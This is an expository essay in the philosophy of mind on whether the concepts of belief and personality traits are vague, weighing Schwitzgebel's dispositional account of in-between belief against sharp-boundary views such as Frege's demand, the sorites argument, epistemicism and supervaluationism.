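# Vague boundaries in the concepts of belief and personality, and whether imprecision is a fault

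## Dispositions, borderline cases and what a sharp boundary would be

In philosophy, a vague concept is one with borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Standard examples are "bald", "tall" and "heap". Many of the concepts people use to describe one another's minds also seem vague, including belief and personality traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. A person can believe something as mundane as that a coffee mug is on the desk, even when not thinking about the mug. A personality trait is a lasting pattern in how a person acts, thinks and feels, such as being hot-tempered or extraverted.

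On one view, having a belief, like having a personality trait, consists of being disposed to do, think and feel certain things, and nobody can say exactly how many of those things are enough. Philosophers disagree about whether this imprecision is a defect. The disagreement has recently spread to machines, since asking whether a language model believes what it writes requires some idea of what would count as believing it.

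### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do, think or feel something when certain conditions hold. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2000) expresses this as a conditional statement that if condition C holds, object O will, or is likely to, enter state S. Salt, for example, is soluble because it tends to dissolve when placed in water. Entering the water is the trigger, and dissolving is what philosophers call the manifestation.

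A disposition concerns what a thing would do, and it may never show. Salt that never touches water is still soluble. In the 1920s and 1930s, Rudolf Carnap tried to tie "soluble" to what happens to things that are put in water, but his rule left open whether salt that stayed dry was soluble (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). Later philosophers turned to conditionals with "would", such as "the salt would dissolve if someone put it in water".

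A hot-tempered person has several dispositions. Schwitzgebel mentions tendencies to respond angrily to minor provocations, to cool off slowly after a fight, and to feel and express frustration quickly when thwarted. Like the solubility of salt, each has a trigger and a manifestation, although the manifestation may be a feeling that nobody else sees.

These conditionals have exceptions. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material does not break when struck, yet most people would say it is as fragile as before. A hot-tempered man who takes an insult calmly from someone holding a gun has not become even-tempered. The usual solution is to add that the conditional holds only "other things being equal" (in Latin, *ceteris paribus*). Ordinary generalizations need the same qualification. In Schwitzgebel's example, traffic on the Los Angeles freeways slows down around five on weekdays, but not on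 a holiday or if a freak snowstorm has closed the roads.

If nobody can list what the rider excludes, then "a fragile glass breaks when struck, other things being equal" may mean only "it breaks unless it doesn't", which is true of everything. Several philosophers have pressed this worry. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman try to do without the rider by proposing that a thing has a disposition if it would manifest it in a suitable proportion of the possible cases where the trigger occurs. The packed glass counts as fragile because it would break in enough of the ways in which something might strike it. But the possible cases are infinite, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that it is difficult to say what a proportion of them would be. Schwitzgebel is content to leave the exceptions unlisted. He argues that even robust scientific theories have them, and that people with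 a practiced grasp of the subject sort them better than any set of explicit rules could. This is good evidence that people can work with such conditionals, but it does less to explain what the conditionals mean.

People's dispositions also come and go, as David Lewis observes in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Annoyances can make a man irascible, and peace and quiet can soothe him. The gunman only hides the man's temper, whereas a quiet month may remove it for a while. In either case, an observer sees no outburst and has to judge what the man would do in other situations.

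### Borderline cases

Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, to take the examples of Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*. Between them are men with thinning hair of whom it seems wrong to say either. Neither the concept of baldness nor the way people use the word picks out a number of hairs at which baldness stops. (An old argument, the sorites, exploits this by removing one hair at a time.)

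A borderline case is one to which a concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the other facts. The last condition excludes cases where the doubt comes only from missing information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, people cannot tell by looking whether a certain boy is obese. His mother can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in meters, and a result above 30 counts as obese on this test. If she is still in doubt, she can consult a weight-for-height chart. So far the boy is borderline only relative to a method. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible method would settle the question, and the doubt then seems to lie in the concept of obesity rather than in the tests. A man 1.8 meters tall is an absolute borderline case of "tall", because measuring him again to the nearest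 millimeter would not settle whether he is tall.

A case can be untypical without being borderline, though the two are easy to confuse. A penguin is an untypical bird, but it is clearly a bird. Similarly, a person who never shouts but always slams doors might be clearly hot-tempered, even though they show it in an unusual way.

Adding a third category, "borderline", also doesn't remove all the difficulties. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, and nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. Some philosophers think this second layer of vagueness is an illusion. If they are wrong, sorting cases into "yes", "no" and "borderline" leaves two blurred boundaries instead of one.

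### Ambiguity, generality, ignorance and low confidence

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and a speaker can remove the doubt by explaining which one she meant. She cannot do the same for "tall". If she says that by "tall" she means "over 185 cm", her listeners will think she is using the word in a special way for her own purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity because a vague word has many possible exact readings, but it adds that these readings are close together ("over 185 cm", "over 186 cm"), while the meanings of "bat" are unrelated. The label matters little if we remember that explaining the intended meaning resolves ordinary ambiguity but not borderline cases.

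A term's generality is how much it covers. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases, so a term can be general without being vague. Arguments in praise of vagueness often praise generality instead, such as the argument that it is convenient to call a sweater red without checking whether it is scarlet, and that broad categories like this make language easier to learn and use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness objects that this explains why people want broad categories, but not why those categories have blurred edges.

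Vagueness also differs from ignorance of the facts. Counting Mary's siblings will settle whether she has 11, but it may not settle whether she has many. Likewise, as *Vagueness, Language, and Ontology* puts it, no amount of studying heaps will reveal the minimum number of grains in one. Epistemicists hold the controversial view that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. They think a sharp line separates the bald from the not bald, but that people cannot know where it is. Even they do not think that a closer look at a man's head would reveal it.

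Borderline belief also differs from low credence, where credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. A person waiting for a fair coin to land may have a credence of 0.5 in heads without her state of mind being vague. Schwitzgebel gives the invented example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. At lunch with a friend, she sincerely denies that he does. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his denials. A credence of 0.6 would describe her badly, because she is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others. One could reply that her credence changes during the day. Schwitzgebel responds by asking what she believes while she is working hard on a client's account and not thinking about her son. He holds that somebody could know everything about Geraldine and still have no simple answer.

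### Where a dispositional concept can be vague

Whether someone is bald depends on a single quantity, how much hair they have, if one ignores how it is arranged. Concepts such as "hot-tempered" can be vague in more than one respect.

The most obvious source of vagueness is the number of dispositions required. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* takes up William Alston's example of the same vagueness in the word "religion": an activity that meets all of the usual criteria is a religion, one that meets none is not, and for one that meets a middling number the word neither applies nor fails to apply. The problem is worse for beliefs and traits because the list of relevant dispositions has no end. Schwitzgebel says that a description fits better the greater the proportion of the associated dispositions a person has. As he acknowledges, he can only mean this roughly, because there is no total from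 which to calculate a proportion.

Some dispositions are central to being hot-tempered and others marginal, so they may deserve different weights. Suppose there were only the three dispositions listed earlier. Ann flares up at trifles but calms down quickly and does not mind being thwarted. Ben rarely flares up, but he stays angry for days and cannot bear to be thwarted. By a simple count, Ben is more hot-tempered, with two dispositions to Ann's one. But if flaring up has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, Ann is more hot-tempered, with a score of 0.6 to Ben's 0.4. The ordinary meaning of "hot-tempered" does not fix these weights, and they may reasonably differ with the purpose. An employer filling a job at a complaints desk will care most about flaring up, while someone choosing a housemate may care more about how long the anger lasts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science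 describes this kind of vagueness for "intelligent", which leaves open which qualities count and how to combine them.

Finally, a single disposition may be only partly present. Suppose Ann responds angrily to four minor provocations out of ten. It is unclear whether she has the disposition to respond angrily to minor provocations, because the conditional uses the word "likely" without a figure, and Manley and Wasserman's account requires only that the proportion be "suitable". Some of her calm responses may also not count against her having the disposition. If she kept quiet because of a threat, the failure to respond angrily is excused. If she was merely distracted, it is harder to say. Schwitzgebel describes a spectrum from clearly excused to clearly unexcused failures, with vague cases in between.

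Drawing a sharp boundary requires several decisions. The rule "at least two of the three" settles how many dispositions are required, but not how often Ann must lose her temper to count as disposed to lose it.

### Boundary, criterion and harm

People arguing about vague concepts tend to conflate three questions: whether the concept has a sharp boundary, whether its users need a criterion they can state, and whether lacking a boundary or a criterion does any harm.

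Whether a concept has a sharp boundary and whether anyone can state a criterion for it are separate questions. Epistemicists think that "bald" has a sharp boundary and that nobody can say where it is, yet people use the word without trouble. So an argument that every concept has a sharp boundary would not show that anyone needs to know where it is. Stating a criterion also doesn't guarantee precision. If "hot-tempered" is defined as "responds angrily to minor provocations", "minor" is as vague as "hot-tempered".

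Whether there is a boundary may depend largely on the subject. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021), Schwitzgebel allows that the world sometimes divides into neat types that a science can sort without much difficulty. At other times, he claims, it is full of intermediate cases, where plausible criteria conflict.

Stating an exact criterion for some words would be a mistake. A pupil who thinks that "noonish" means "within ten minutes of noon" has not learned the word, and a teacher can test this by checking whether the pupil recognizes borderline cases. This may not hold for every vague word. The philosopher Diana Raffman reports that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that competent speakers are sometimes free to treat a vague word as exact.

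Vagueness can be harmless without being useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares it to echoes in a room, a side effect that listeners learn to ignore. Varzi describes a well-known theory of vagueness as capturing the thought that people speak vaguely because the vagueness of their words does not ordinarily matter. If vagueness were merely harmless, removing it would still be an improvement wherever that was easy. Programming languages and the notation for checkers manage without it. To defend imprecision as an advantage, one has to show that people do better with the vague concept than they would with a sharpened replacement.

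Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2026) sets out rough conditions for "belief*", his term for belief-like dispositions in a machine, which doesn't imply that the machine is conscious. He calls the imprecision of these conditions "a feature, not a bug". He says the same of human beliefs and personality traits, whose concepts he says have fuzzy borders and take expertise to apply.

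One rival position, rooted in the work of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, is that concepts need sharp boundaries to be fit for exact reasoning. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism* (2018), argue that believing something means standing in the right relation to a mental representation. They hold that the mind acquires, stores and changes these representations according to regularities that psychology can discover. Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich argued in the early 1980s that a mature science of the mind would replace the concept of belief.

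## The case for fuzzy boundaries: belief as fit to a pattern of dispositions

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described what it is to believe that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this says so without hesitation, agrees when others say it, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it. The believer also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. The solubility of salt shows itself only when the salt dissolves, but a belief, according to Ryle, is a disposition that shows itself in many ways.

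Philosophers usually remember Ryle as a behaviorist who hoped to translate talk about minds into talk about behavior. But his passage covers thoughts and feelings, such as imagining accidents, as well as actions, such as skating warily, so Schwitzgebel reads it as an early, if wavering, version of his own view. Unlike the behaviorists, Schwitzgebel does not try to define belief without mentioning other mental states, so he avoids an old objection. In an example of Roderick Chisholm's, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railroad terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up, and Schwitzgebel can mention that desire, while a behaviorist cannot. Schwitzgebel can also accept that Galen Strawson's imaginary "weather watchers", who are unable to act on their beliefs about the weather, really have those beliefs, because they still have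 the experiences and make the inferences that go with them.

### The stereotype for "there is beer in the fridge"

Schwitzgebel adapts the idea of a stereotype from Hilary Putnam. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, but a white tiger with three legs is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with a belief or a trait.

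Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions in this stereotype into three kinds:

- Behavioral dispositions: Joe would say that there is beer in the fridge, look there if he wanted one, and offer one to a thirsty guest.
- Phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences: he would say silently to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and feel surprised to find none.
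- Cognitive dispositions, which lead to mental states that are not just experiences: he would conclude that there is beer in the house, and might form new desires or habits that suit the belief.

Nobody learns such an endless list item by item; people extend it when they need to. Perhaps nobody had considered the belief that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard before Schwitzgebel mentioned it, but anyone can guess how a person with that belief would react to seeing Ed bowl. People mostly agree about the central dispositions but disagree about the marginal ones. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) lets the judgment of well-educated English speakers fix the stereotype by default, and relies on narrower groups for specialist labels.

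Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Even the best candidate for a sufficient one, the tendency to assent inwardly when the thought comes up, is not enough. A student can feel approval for a sentence from Kant that she barely understands, and self-deceived people assent to things they do not wholly believe. Putting a belief into words, even to oneself, isn't necessary either. He describes a man who believes that he is God's gift to women but may never say so. The man expects women to welcome his advances, and when they rebuff him he explains it away or soon forgets it.

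Schwitzgebel concludes that to believe something is to match the stereotype for that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". He leaves it to judgment what is appropriate in a given context. In one of his examples, a child studying for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she is unsure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If the question is how she will do on a quiz about dates, it is fair to say she believes that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620. The philosopher Maura Tumulty, in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, adds that the same description might mislead a psychologist studying children's views of racial justice. The child's state of mind is the same in both cases, but the best short description of it is different.

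### Excused deviations

Joe may believe there is beer and still not offer his guest one. If he is stingy, or if speaking would set off a bomb, this failure does not count against his having the belief. Schwitzgebel calls this an excused deviation from the stereotype. But if the guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none, and he is not lying, being threatened or misunderstanding the question, the natural conclusion is that he does not realize the beer is there.

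Schwitzgebel considers telling these cases apart by the principle that an excused deviation is contained. Joe will offer beer again once the bomb is gone, and he may be thinking about the beer even while he keeps quiet. The unexcused denial suggests that he will depart from the stereotype in other ways too, such as by going out to buy beer. Schwitzgebel objects that this principle adds almost nothing to "other things being equal", because people accept an exception to any generalization that remains broadly reliable in spite of it.

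Schwitzgebel thinks that judging a deviation means estimating how wide a range of circumstances it will affect and deciding how much those circumstances matter. The range is a matter of fact, but how much the circumstances matter depends on what the person judging wants to know, which is one reason to doubt that a rule could replace the judgment. The principle of containment may still be more useful than he allows. An observer who applies it will look at the right evidence, which is what Joe does once the bomb has gone, and two observers could agree about that even if they disagreed about its importance.

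Tumulty makes a further distinction that Schwitzgebel leaves implicit. An excuse shows that the person still has the disposition but something is blocking it, as when someone keeps quiet about a surprise party because the guest of honor is in the room. Other explanations show that the person has lost the disposition. A man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may no longer have any tendency to state his beliefs. The vow at first only held the tendency back and later destroyed it, perhaps with no exact moment of change. So the line between excuses and other explanations has borderline cases of its own.

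Tumulty uses the distinction to examine delusions. People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, yet many never call the police. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie, who use Schwitzgebel's account to argue that delusions are beliefs, suggest that some patients fail to act because they fear being committed to a hospital. Tumulty agrees that this fear would be an excuse, but she doubts that excuses explain enough of what patients do. She cites a 1993 study in which Buchanan and colleagues reported how 79 patients responded when an interviewer pointed out a possible contradiction in their delusion. Fifty-four ignored it, and 20 changed how firmly they held the delusion, at least during the interview. Only one explained the contradiction away in terms of the delusion, which is what Tumulty would expect of someone who believed it. We cannot tell from a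 single interview how many of the 54 lacked the disposition to deal with contrary evidence and how many had it but didn't show it, but Tumulty claims only that they cannot all have had an excuse.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argues that "believes" is vague, starting from the limits on excuses. If every deviation from a belief's stereotype had an excuse, one could defend any claim about what anyone believes, so some deviations must have none. It would also be a strange law of nature if everyone who came close to matching a stereotype matched it completely, apart from excused deviations. Some people must therefore match only in part, and they can do so in many combinations. If no bright line divides the combinations that amount to believing from the rest, "believes" has borderline cases. Epistemicists, who believe in a hidden line, would resist only this last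 step. Schwitzgebel adds that the other leading theories of belief face the same argument, because a state can also play only part of a belief's causal role.

### Ellen and Geraldine

Schwitzgebel describes someone who has some but not all of the dispositions of a belief as in between believing and failing to believe. His two main examples, both invented, are Ellen and Geraldine. Ellen studied Spanish in high school, and words such as "mesa" and "niña" have led her to accept that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, although some, such as "anarquista", can also be masculine. Geraldine is the mother, mentioned earlier, whose son Adam smokes marijuana.

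| | Dispositions that fit the belief | Dispositions that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen: "All Spanish nouns ending in 'a' are feminine" | She agrees cheerfully and sincerely when someone states the rule. In most circumstances no exception occurs to her. | She correctly uses "anarquista" and "bolchevista" as masculine when she needs to. She would reject the rule if one of these words came to mind. |
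| Geraldine: "Adam smokes marijuana" | She is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She accuses him and sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. | She criticizes a friend whose daughter uses drugs and sincerely denies that Adam has a similar problem. She defends him when her husband worries. In other moods she would take back what she told the therapist. |

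It is fair to say that Ellen believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes when she speaks, because she handles the exceptions correctly. Similarly, a friend wondering whether to mention Adam's habit to Geraldine over lunch should expect her to react like a mother who believes he doesn't smoke, but Adam, coming home at two in the morning, should expect her to react like one who believes he does. A therapist would need to know about both reactions, and a simple yes or no would leave one out.

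Schwitzgebel claims that a description of all these dispositions leaves nothing to find out about what Ellen and Geraldine "really" believe. Philosophers who think of a belief as a stored representation disagree, since they can still ask what each woman's mind has stored. Schwitzgebel does allow that we can ask why each woman has some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks others. Ellen has never compared her rule with the exceptions she knows and would probably give it up after a little reflection, whereas Geraldine has a reason to avoid reflecting.

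He lists other patterns, several of them ordinary. A driver may know exactly when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway without being able to say when. Someone forgetting an old telephone number can at first recite it easily, then only with a prompt, and later perhaps only pick it out from a few alternatives. At that stage the person may be sure of the number in one situation and have no idea what it is in another.

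### Could degrees of belief do the same work?

Darrell Rowbottom replied in 2007 that degrees of belief could explain cases like these without a new category. He had no fundamental objection to in-between states, but he thought Schwitzgebel had not shown that there are any. In a passage that Schwitzgebel quotes, Rowbottom suggests that an in-between believer may simply have a degree of belief that is "highly sensitive to changes in context". Geraldine's credence that Adam smokes might be 0.1 at lunch and 0.95 at two in the morning. She would then be confident at lunch that he doesn't smoke and confident at night that he does, which a fixed credence of 0.6 could not represent.

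It still leaves open Schwitzgebel's question of what Geraldine believes while she is busy with a client's account. Whether someone is jogging depends on what she is doing now, but people go on believing things while they are asleep or thinking about something else. An average of Geraldine's credences would not answer the question, and no fact about her shows how to weight them. If lunch and the small hours count equally, the average is 0.525, which would suit someone who has no idea whether Adam smokes. If lunch counts for three quarters, the average is about 0.31.

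Rowbottom could treat Geraldine's whole schedule of credences, one for each situation, as her attitude instead of averaging them. She would have that schedule even in her sleep. But the schedule is a list of dispositions, and it does not settle whether she believes that Adam smokes. Rowbottom would then keep numerical credences but concede most of the dispositional account of belief.

A harder case for him is Schwitzgebel's fictional example of Juliet, a white philosophy professor. Juliet has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does, and this bias affects her grading. She may undervalue a black student's essay defending intellectual equality even as she reads it and agrees with its conclusion. A credence that shifts between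 situations cannot describe her, because both tendencies operate at once.

Schwitzgebel treats low confidence as one common way of departing from a stereotype, and he does not reject credences. If Joe were only fairly sure there was beer in the fridge, he would offer to check instead of offering a bottle, and he would be less surprised to find none. On this view, a credence describes people well when their confidence is much the same across situations.

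Other philosophers have proposed simpler answers for people like Juliet. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that she believes what she concludes on reflection, and Gendler calls her automatic responses "alief". Gendler's main reason is that beliefs, unlike habits, respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that a person who starts parking in a new lot may soon walk toward it without thinking, whereas many liberals would be slow to change their views about racial equality if contrary evidence appeared. David Hunter would say instead that Juliet has the racist belief but is alienated from it. Schwitzgebel finds this appealing but thinks it leaves out what she sincerely concludes. Brie Gertler seems to allow that such a person believes both things. To make sense of that, one has to say in which respects Juliet believes each, and Schwitzgebel thinks that doing so already amounts to describing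 her as in between.

He admits that his dispute with Zimmerman and Gendler is partly about words, and he prefers his own usage largely for moral reasons. If sincere judgment were enough for belief, Juliet could congratulate herself on her egalitarian beliefs without changing how she treats her students. This argument is better support for using the word "belief" his way than for the claim that people already do.

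### Flexibility and the comparison with traits

Juliet also illustrates why Schwitzgebel regards vagueness as an advantage. If someone wants to know which side she will take in a debate, it is right to say that she believes in racial equality. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, it is fair to say that she doesn't. A fixed cut-off would give both the questioner and the student seeking advice the same answer, which would mislead one of them. Schwitzgebel argues that vagueness and dependence on context let people adapt talk of belief to their needs, and that insisting on a yes or no to every question would make it less useful.

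To support this, he points to other concepts that involve many dispositions. His computer is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on an airplane, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Few people are wholly extraverted or wholly introverted, and he thinks the best way to describe someone in the middle is often to say what they are like in different situations. He also notes that some characteristics, such as being self-confident, loving children or believing that one is God's gift to women, seem to fall between attitudes and traits, which would be surprising if the two were entirely different structures.

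However, a concept can depend on context without being vague. Two airlines may set different limits for a "large" suitcase, and both limits may be exact. The example of Juliet shows that no single cut-off suits every purpose, but not that a cut-off would be harmful for any one purpose. Vagueness lets people speak without first agreeing on a limit, which saves effort when purposes vary so much and nobody can list all the relevant dispositions.

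Fuzzy boundaries are less helpful where people need a definite answer. Lisa Bortolotti, who holds that most delusions are beliefs, considers a "sliding scale" on which some people only partly believe things. *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs* (Tumulty 2011) reports that she rejects it for her purposes because the scale makes it harder to say definitely whether someone's behavior was intentional, which matters in ethics.

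Schwitzgebel also acknowledges that the stereotypes would have little use if most people were as divided as Ellen and Geraldine. They are useful because someone with some of the dispositions usually has many of the others, so a listener who learns that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge can predict a good deal about him. Psychologists can measure how far this holds for personality traits.

### Whether an in-between believer is at fault

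Schwitzgebel himself has doubts about comparing beliefs to traits. In 2015 he noted that there seems to be nothing wrong with someone who looks forward to parties on some days and dreads them on others; that person is just an in-between extravert. But if someone acts on some days as if Earth were the third planet from the Sun and on others as if it were the fourth, with no excuse, something has gone wrong. If beliefs and traits have the same structure, it is not obvious why only the second person should seem confused.

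Part of Schwitzgebel's answer is that the difference is smaller than it looks. Personality can also be divided in odd ways, as it would be in someone who loved parties only when the wall to their left was beige. And many in-between believers are not at fault, including people with moderate confidence and drivers who cannot describe how they steer. He also suggests that beliefs have a function that traits lack. It is good to keep track of one's surroundings and act accordingly, and someone with badly divided dispositions fails to do so. One of his readers gave the example of a person who carries an umbrella but wears a silk shirt that rain would ruin. That person is bound to have made at least one bad choice, while someone who is outgoing on Tuesdays and shy on Wednesdays may not have made any. Schwitzgebel said that he had not decided whether his answers were enough.

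The worry makes traits a less convincing model for belief. An in-between extravert is an ordinary kind of person, and a vague concept describes her accurately, whereas one could say that an in-between believer has failed to meet a clear standard. But the worry does not show that belief has a sharp boundary, since a person's dispositions can partly match a stereotype whether or not she is to blame.

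Tumulty builds this sense of failure into the account. She thinks the stereotypes for beliefs are normative in two ways. Many of the dispositions in them are dispositions to follow norms, such as not denying what one has just affirmed. Having a belief is also a matter of living up to what others expect of someone who holds it. On her view, an in-between believer is often someone who is believing badly, and we need not look for some other state to attribute to that person. She compares this to singing "Tea for Two" out of tune, which does not mean one is singing a different song.

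Tumulty adds, following Victoria McGeer, that people ascribe beliefs partly to influence one another. If Geraldine's husband tells her, "You know he smokes," he is both describing her and urging her to face it, and if she responds, the description may become true. Schwitzgebel agrees that the stereotypes contain norms and extends the point to traits and desires. If someone sometimes loves ice cream and sometimes detests it, for no apparent reason, people want to know whether she "really" likes it. In the 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel says that people shape themselves to fit categories such as "political liberal", and that others can call on them to explain themselves when they depart from the pattern.

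Tumulty describes a drawback of these norms. If we can choose the word "believes" simply because it is convenient for an audience, it is easy to say that deluded people believe their delusions. But saying so settles very little, because someone who finds it more convenient to say that a patient imagines his wife's kidnapping would be equally entitled to do so. If norms decide what counts as a belief, the word matters more, for example when we judge whether someone is responsible for a harmful act, and we have less freedom to adjust the description to the audience. But many deluded people then fall short of full belief, and so do many healthy people with irrational convictions.

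### Who groups the dispositions together

A person who believes there is beer on the shelf is disposed to offer a guest one and to feel surprised if the shelf is empty. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Devin Sanchez Curry (2023) asks what makes such different dispositions part of a single belief. He favors the answer that people group them together in the models they use to understand one another. This is a form of interpretivism, the view that to believe something is to be a person whom others can aptly interpret as believing it. Curry argues that if the dispositions instead belonged together because a single inner state produced them all, the belief would be that state, and the dispositions would be only its effects.

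Curry reads Schwitzgebel as already an interpretivist, because a dispositional stereotype is a model of this kind. It follows that there could be no beliefs without interpreters, even if all the dispositions remained. Curry compares beliefs to nutrients. A peach would contain the same chemicals if no animal could digest it, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients.

Krzysztof Poslajko, whom Curry is answering, thinks that dispositionalism works well without this addition and is simpler for it. Curry replies that Poslajko has offered no other way to group the dispositions. Curry also considers whether evolution could group them by giving certain patterns a purpose, and argues that this theory would need interpreters too. His case depends on there being no further option, but he says only that he knows of none. Schwitzgebel has little reason to resist Curry's view, because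 asking what belief really is, apart from anyone's purposes, seems to him like asking whether an ace is really the highest card, whatever game people are playing.

Curry, by contrast, holds that there is usually, and perhaps always, a definite fact about what someone believes relative to each interpreter. In his example, a parishioner believes one thing relative to the priest's way of interpreting him and another relative to the deacon's. On this view, Juliet would definitely believe in racial equality relative to her opponent in a debate and definitely not believe in it relative to a student choosing a class. But these answers are definite only if each interpreter's model is detailed enough to settle the case. The student has a rough idea of how someone who believes in racial equality behaves, and it may not cover a professor who grades nine essays out of ten fairly.

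## The case for sharp boundaries: the sorites argument and exact language

### Frege's demand

Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, denied that anything with blurred edges could be a concept. He compared a concept to an area on a plane, which needs an edge all the way round. In the second volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1903), he required the definition of a concept to settle, for every object, whether that object falls under it, though he allowed that people may know too little to find the answer.

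His reason was that logic relies on such answers. Many proofs show that a conclusion follows whether some claim is true or false. People reason about belief this way too. Someone might argue that Geraldine, the mother whose son Adam smokes marijuana, must be insincere with somebody. If she believes that he smokes, she deceives her friend at lunch. If she doesn't believe it, she accuses Adam at night of something she doesn't believe. But if Geraldine is in between believing and not believing, neither case seems to cover her. Anyone who defends a vague concept of belief has to say which arguments of this kind can still be relied on.

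Frege and Bertrand Russell concluded that logic does not apply to vague words and that an ideal language would contain none. W. V. Quine also favored eliminating vague terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), he admitted that this might mean losing some ordinary ways of talking, but thought the loss worth accepting to keep the "sweet simplicity" of classical logic. For the topic of belief the loss is large, because logic would then apply to almost nothing people say about one another's minds.

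### The sorites argument for belief

A much older argument, the sorites, makes Frege's demand harder to dismiss. Its name comes from the Greek word for a heap, and historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. The argument applies to belief as well as to heaps.

Nora once knew that her telephone number was 555-0142, and since moving house she has slowly forgotten it. Divide the forgetting into 1,000 steps, each so small that nobody, including Nora, could notice it. At step 0 she rattles the number off. At step 1,000 it means nothing to her, even when she sees it on a short list. The argument then has 1,001 premises:

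- At step 0, Nora believes that her number was 555-0142.
- If she believes it at step 0, she believes it at step 1.
- If she believes it at step 1, she believes it at step 2.
- And so on, up to: if she believes it at step 999, she believes it at step 1,000.

It follows that Nora believes it at step 1,000, which is plainly false. Yet the first premise is true, and each of the others seems true, because it would be odd if a loss too small to notice made the difference between believing and not believing. We can also reason backward from the fact that Nora doesn't believe it at step 1,000 to the claim that she doesn't at step 999, and so on until we conclude that she never believed it.

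This is a problem for anyone who says that belief has no sharp boundary, because they seem to deny that there is a last step at which Nora believes the number. If there is no such step, every "if" premise is true, and she still believes it at the end. In classical logic, if someone believes at the start and not at the end, there must be a last step at which they believe. Calling Nora an in-between believer at the middle steps does not solve the problem, since we can still ask which step is the last at which "she believes it" is quite right.

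### A cut-off that nobody can know

Timothy Williamson accepts that there is a last step. On his epistemicist view, one of the "if" premises is false, perhaps the one that leads from step 612 to step 613, and Frege's logic needs no change. He must then explain why nobody could discover that the last step is 612.

Williamson explains this by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. An observer who judges that Nora believes the number at a given step knows this only if the judgment would also be true at the steps the observer can't reliably tell apart from it. If the margin is 20 steps, an observer can know that Nora believes the number up to step 592, because she will still believe it 20 steps later. From step 593 to step 612 she still believes it, but someone who said so would be right by luck. In the same way, nobody can know that she has stopped believing it until step 633. The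 borderline cases are the 40 steps from 593 to 632, where Nora either believes the number or doesn't, but no observer can know which.

Epistemicism has to explain what makes 612 the right number. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word "believes", through some function that nobody can state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody could recognize this function either, since the only test would be whether it gave the right boundaries, and those are unknowable. Critics add that, at the middle steps, speakers are as reluctant to say that Nora believes the number as to say that she doesn't, so their usage seems to favor neither answer. Williamson replies that the two answers don't have equal standing, because a sentence is false whenever it fails to be true. Even supporters of epistemicism admit that it is hard to believe.

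Evidence about ordinary speakers has not helped much. In 1999, Bonini and colleagues took Italian speakers' use of vague words as evidence for epistemicism. But in *Vagueness, logic and use* (2011), Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach identified several faults in those experiments, and their revised versions did not show the same results.

Nora's husband cannot use an unknowable line at step 612 to guess whether she will remember the number tomorrow, so Williamson's view does not support replacing the ordinary concept of belief with one that has a stated cut-off.

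### True on every precisification

Supervaluationists think there is no hidden line, because speakers have never decided where to put one. There are many ways to make "believes" exact while respecting the clear cases, and each is called a precisification. A sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every precisification, and otherwise neither.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each precisification sets the last step at which Nora believes the claim, and that any step from 300 to 700 is acceptable, which gives 401 precisifications. "Nora believes it at step 200" is true on all of them, and "Nora believes it at step 800" is false on all of them. "Nora believes it at step 500" is true on the 201 that put the last step at 500 or later and false on the other 200, so it is neither true nor false.

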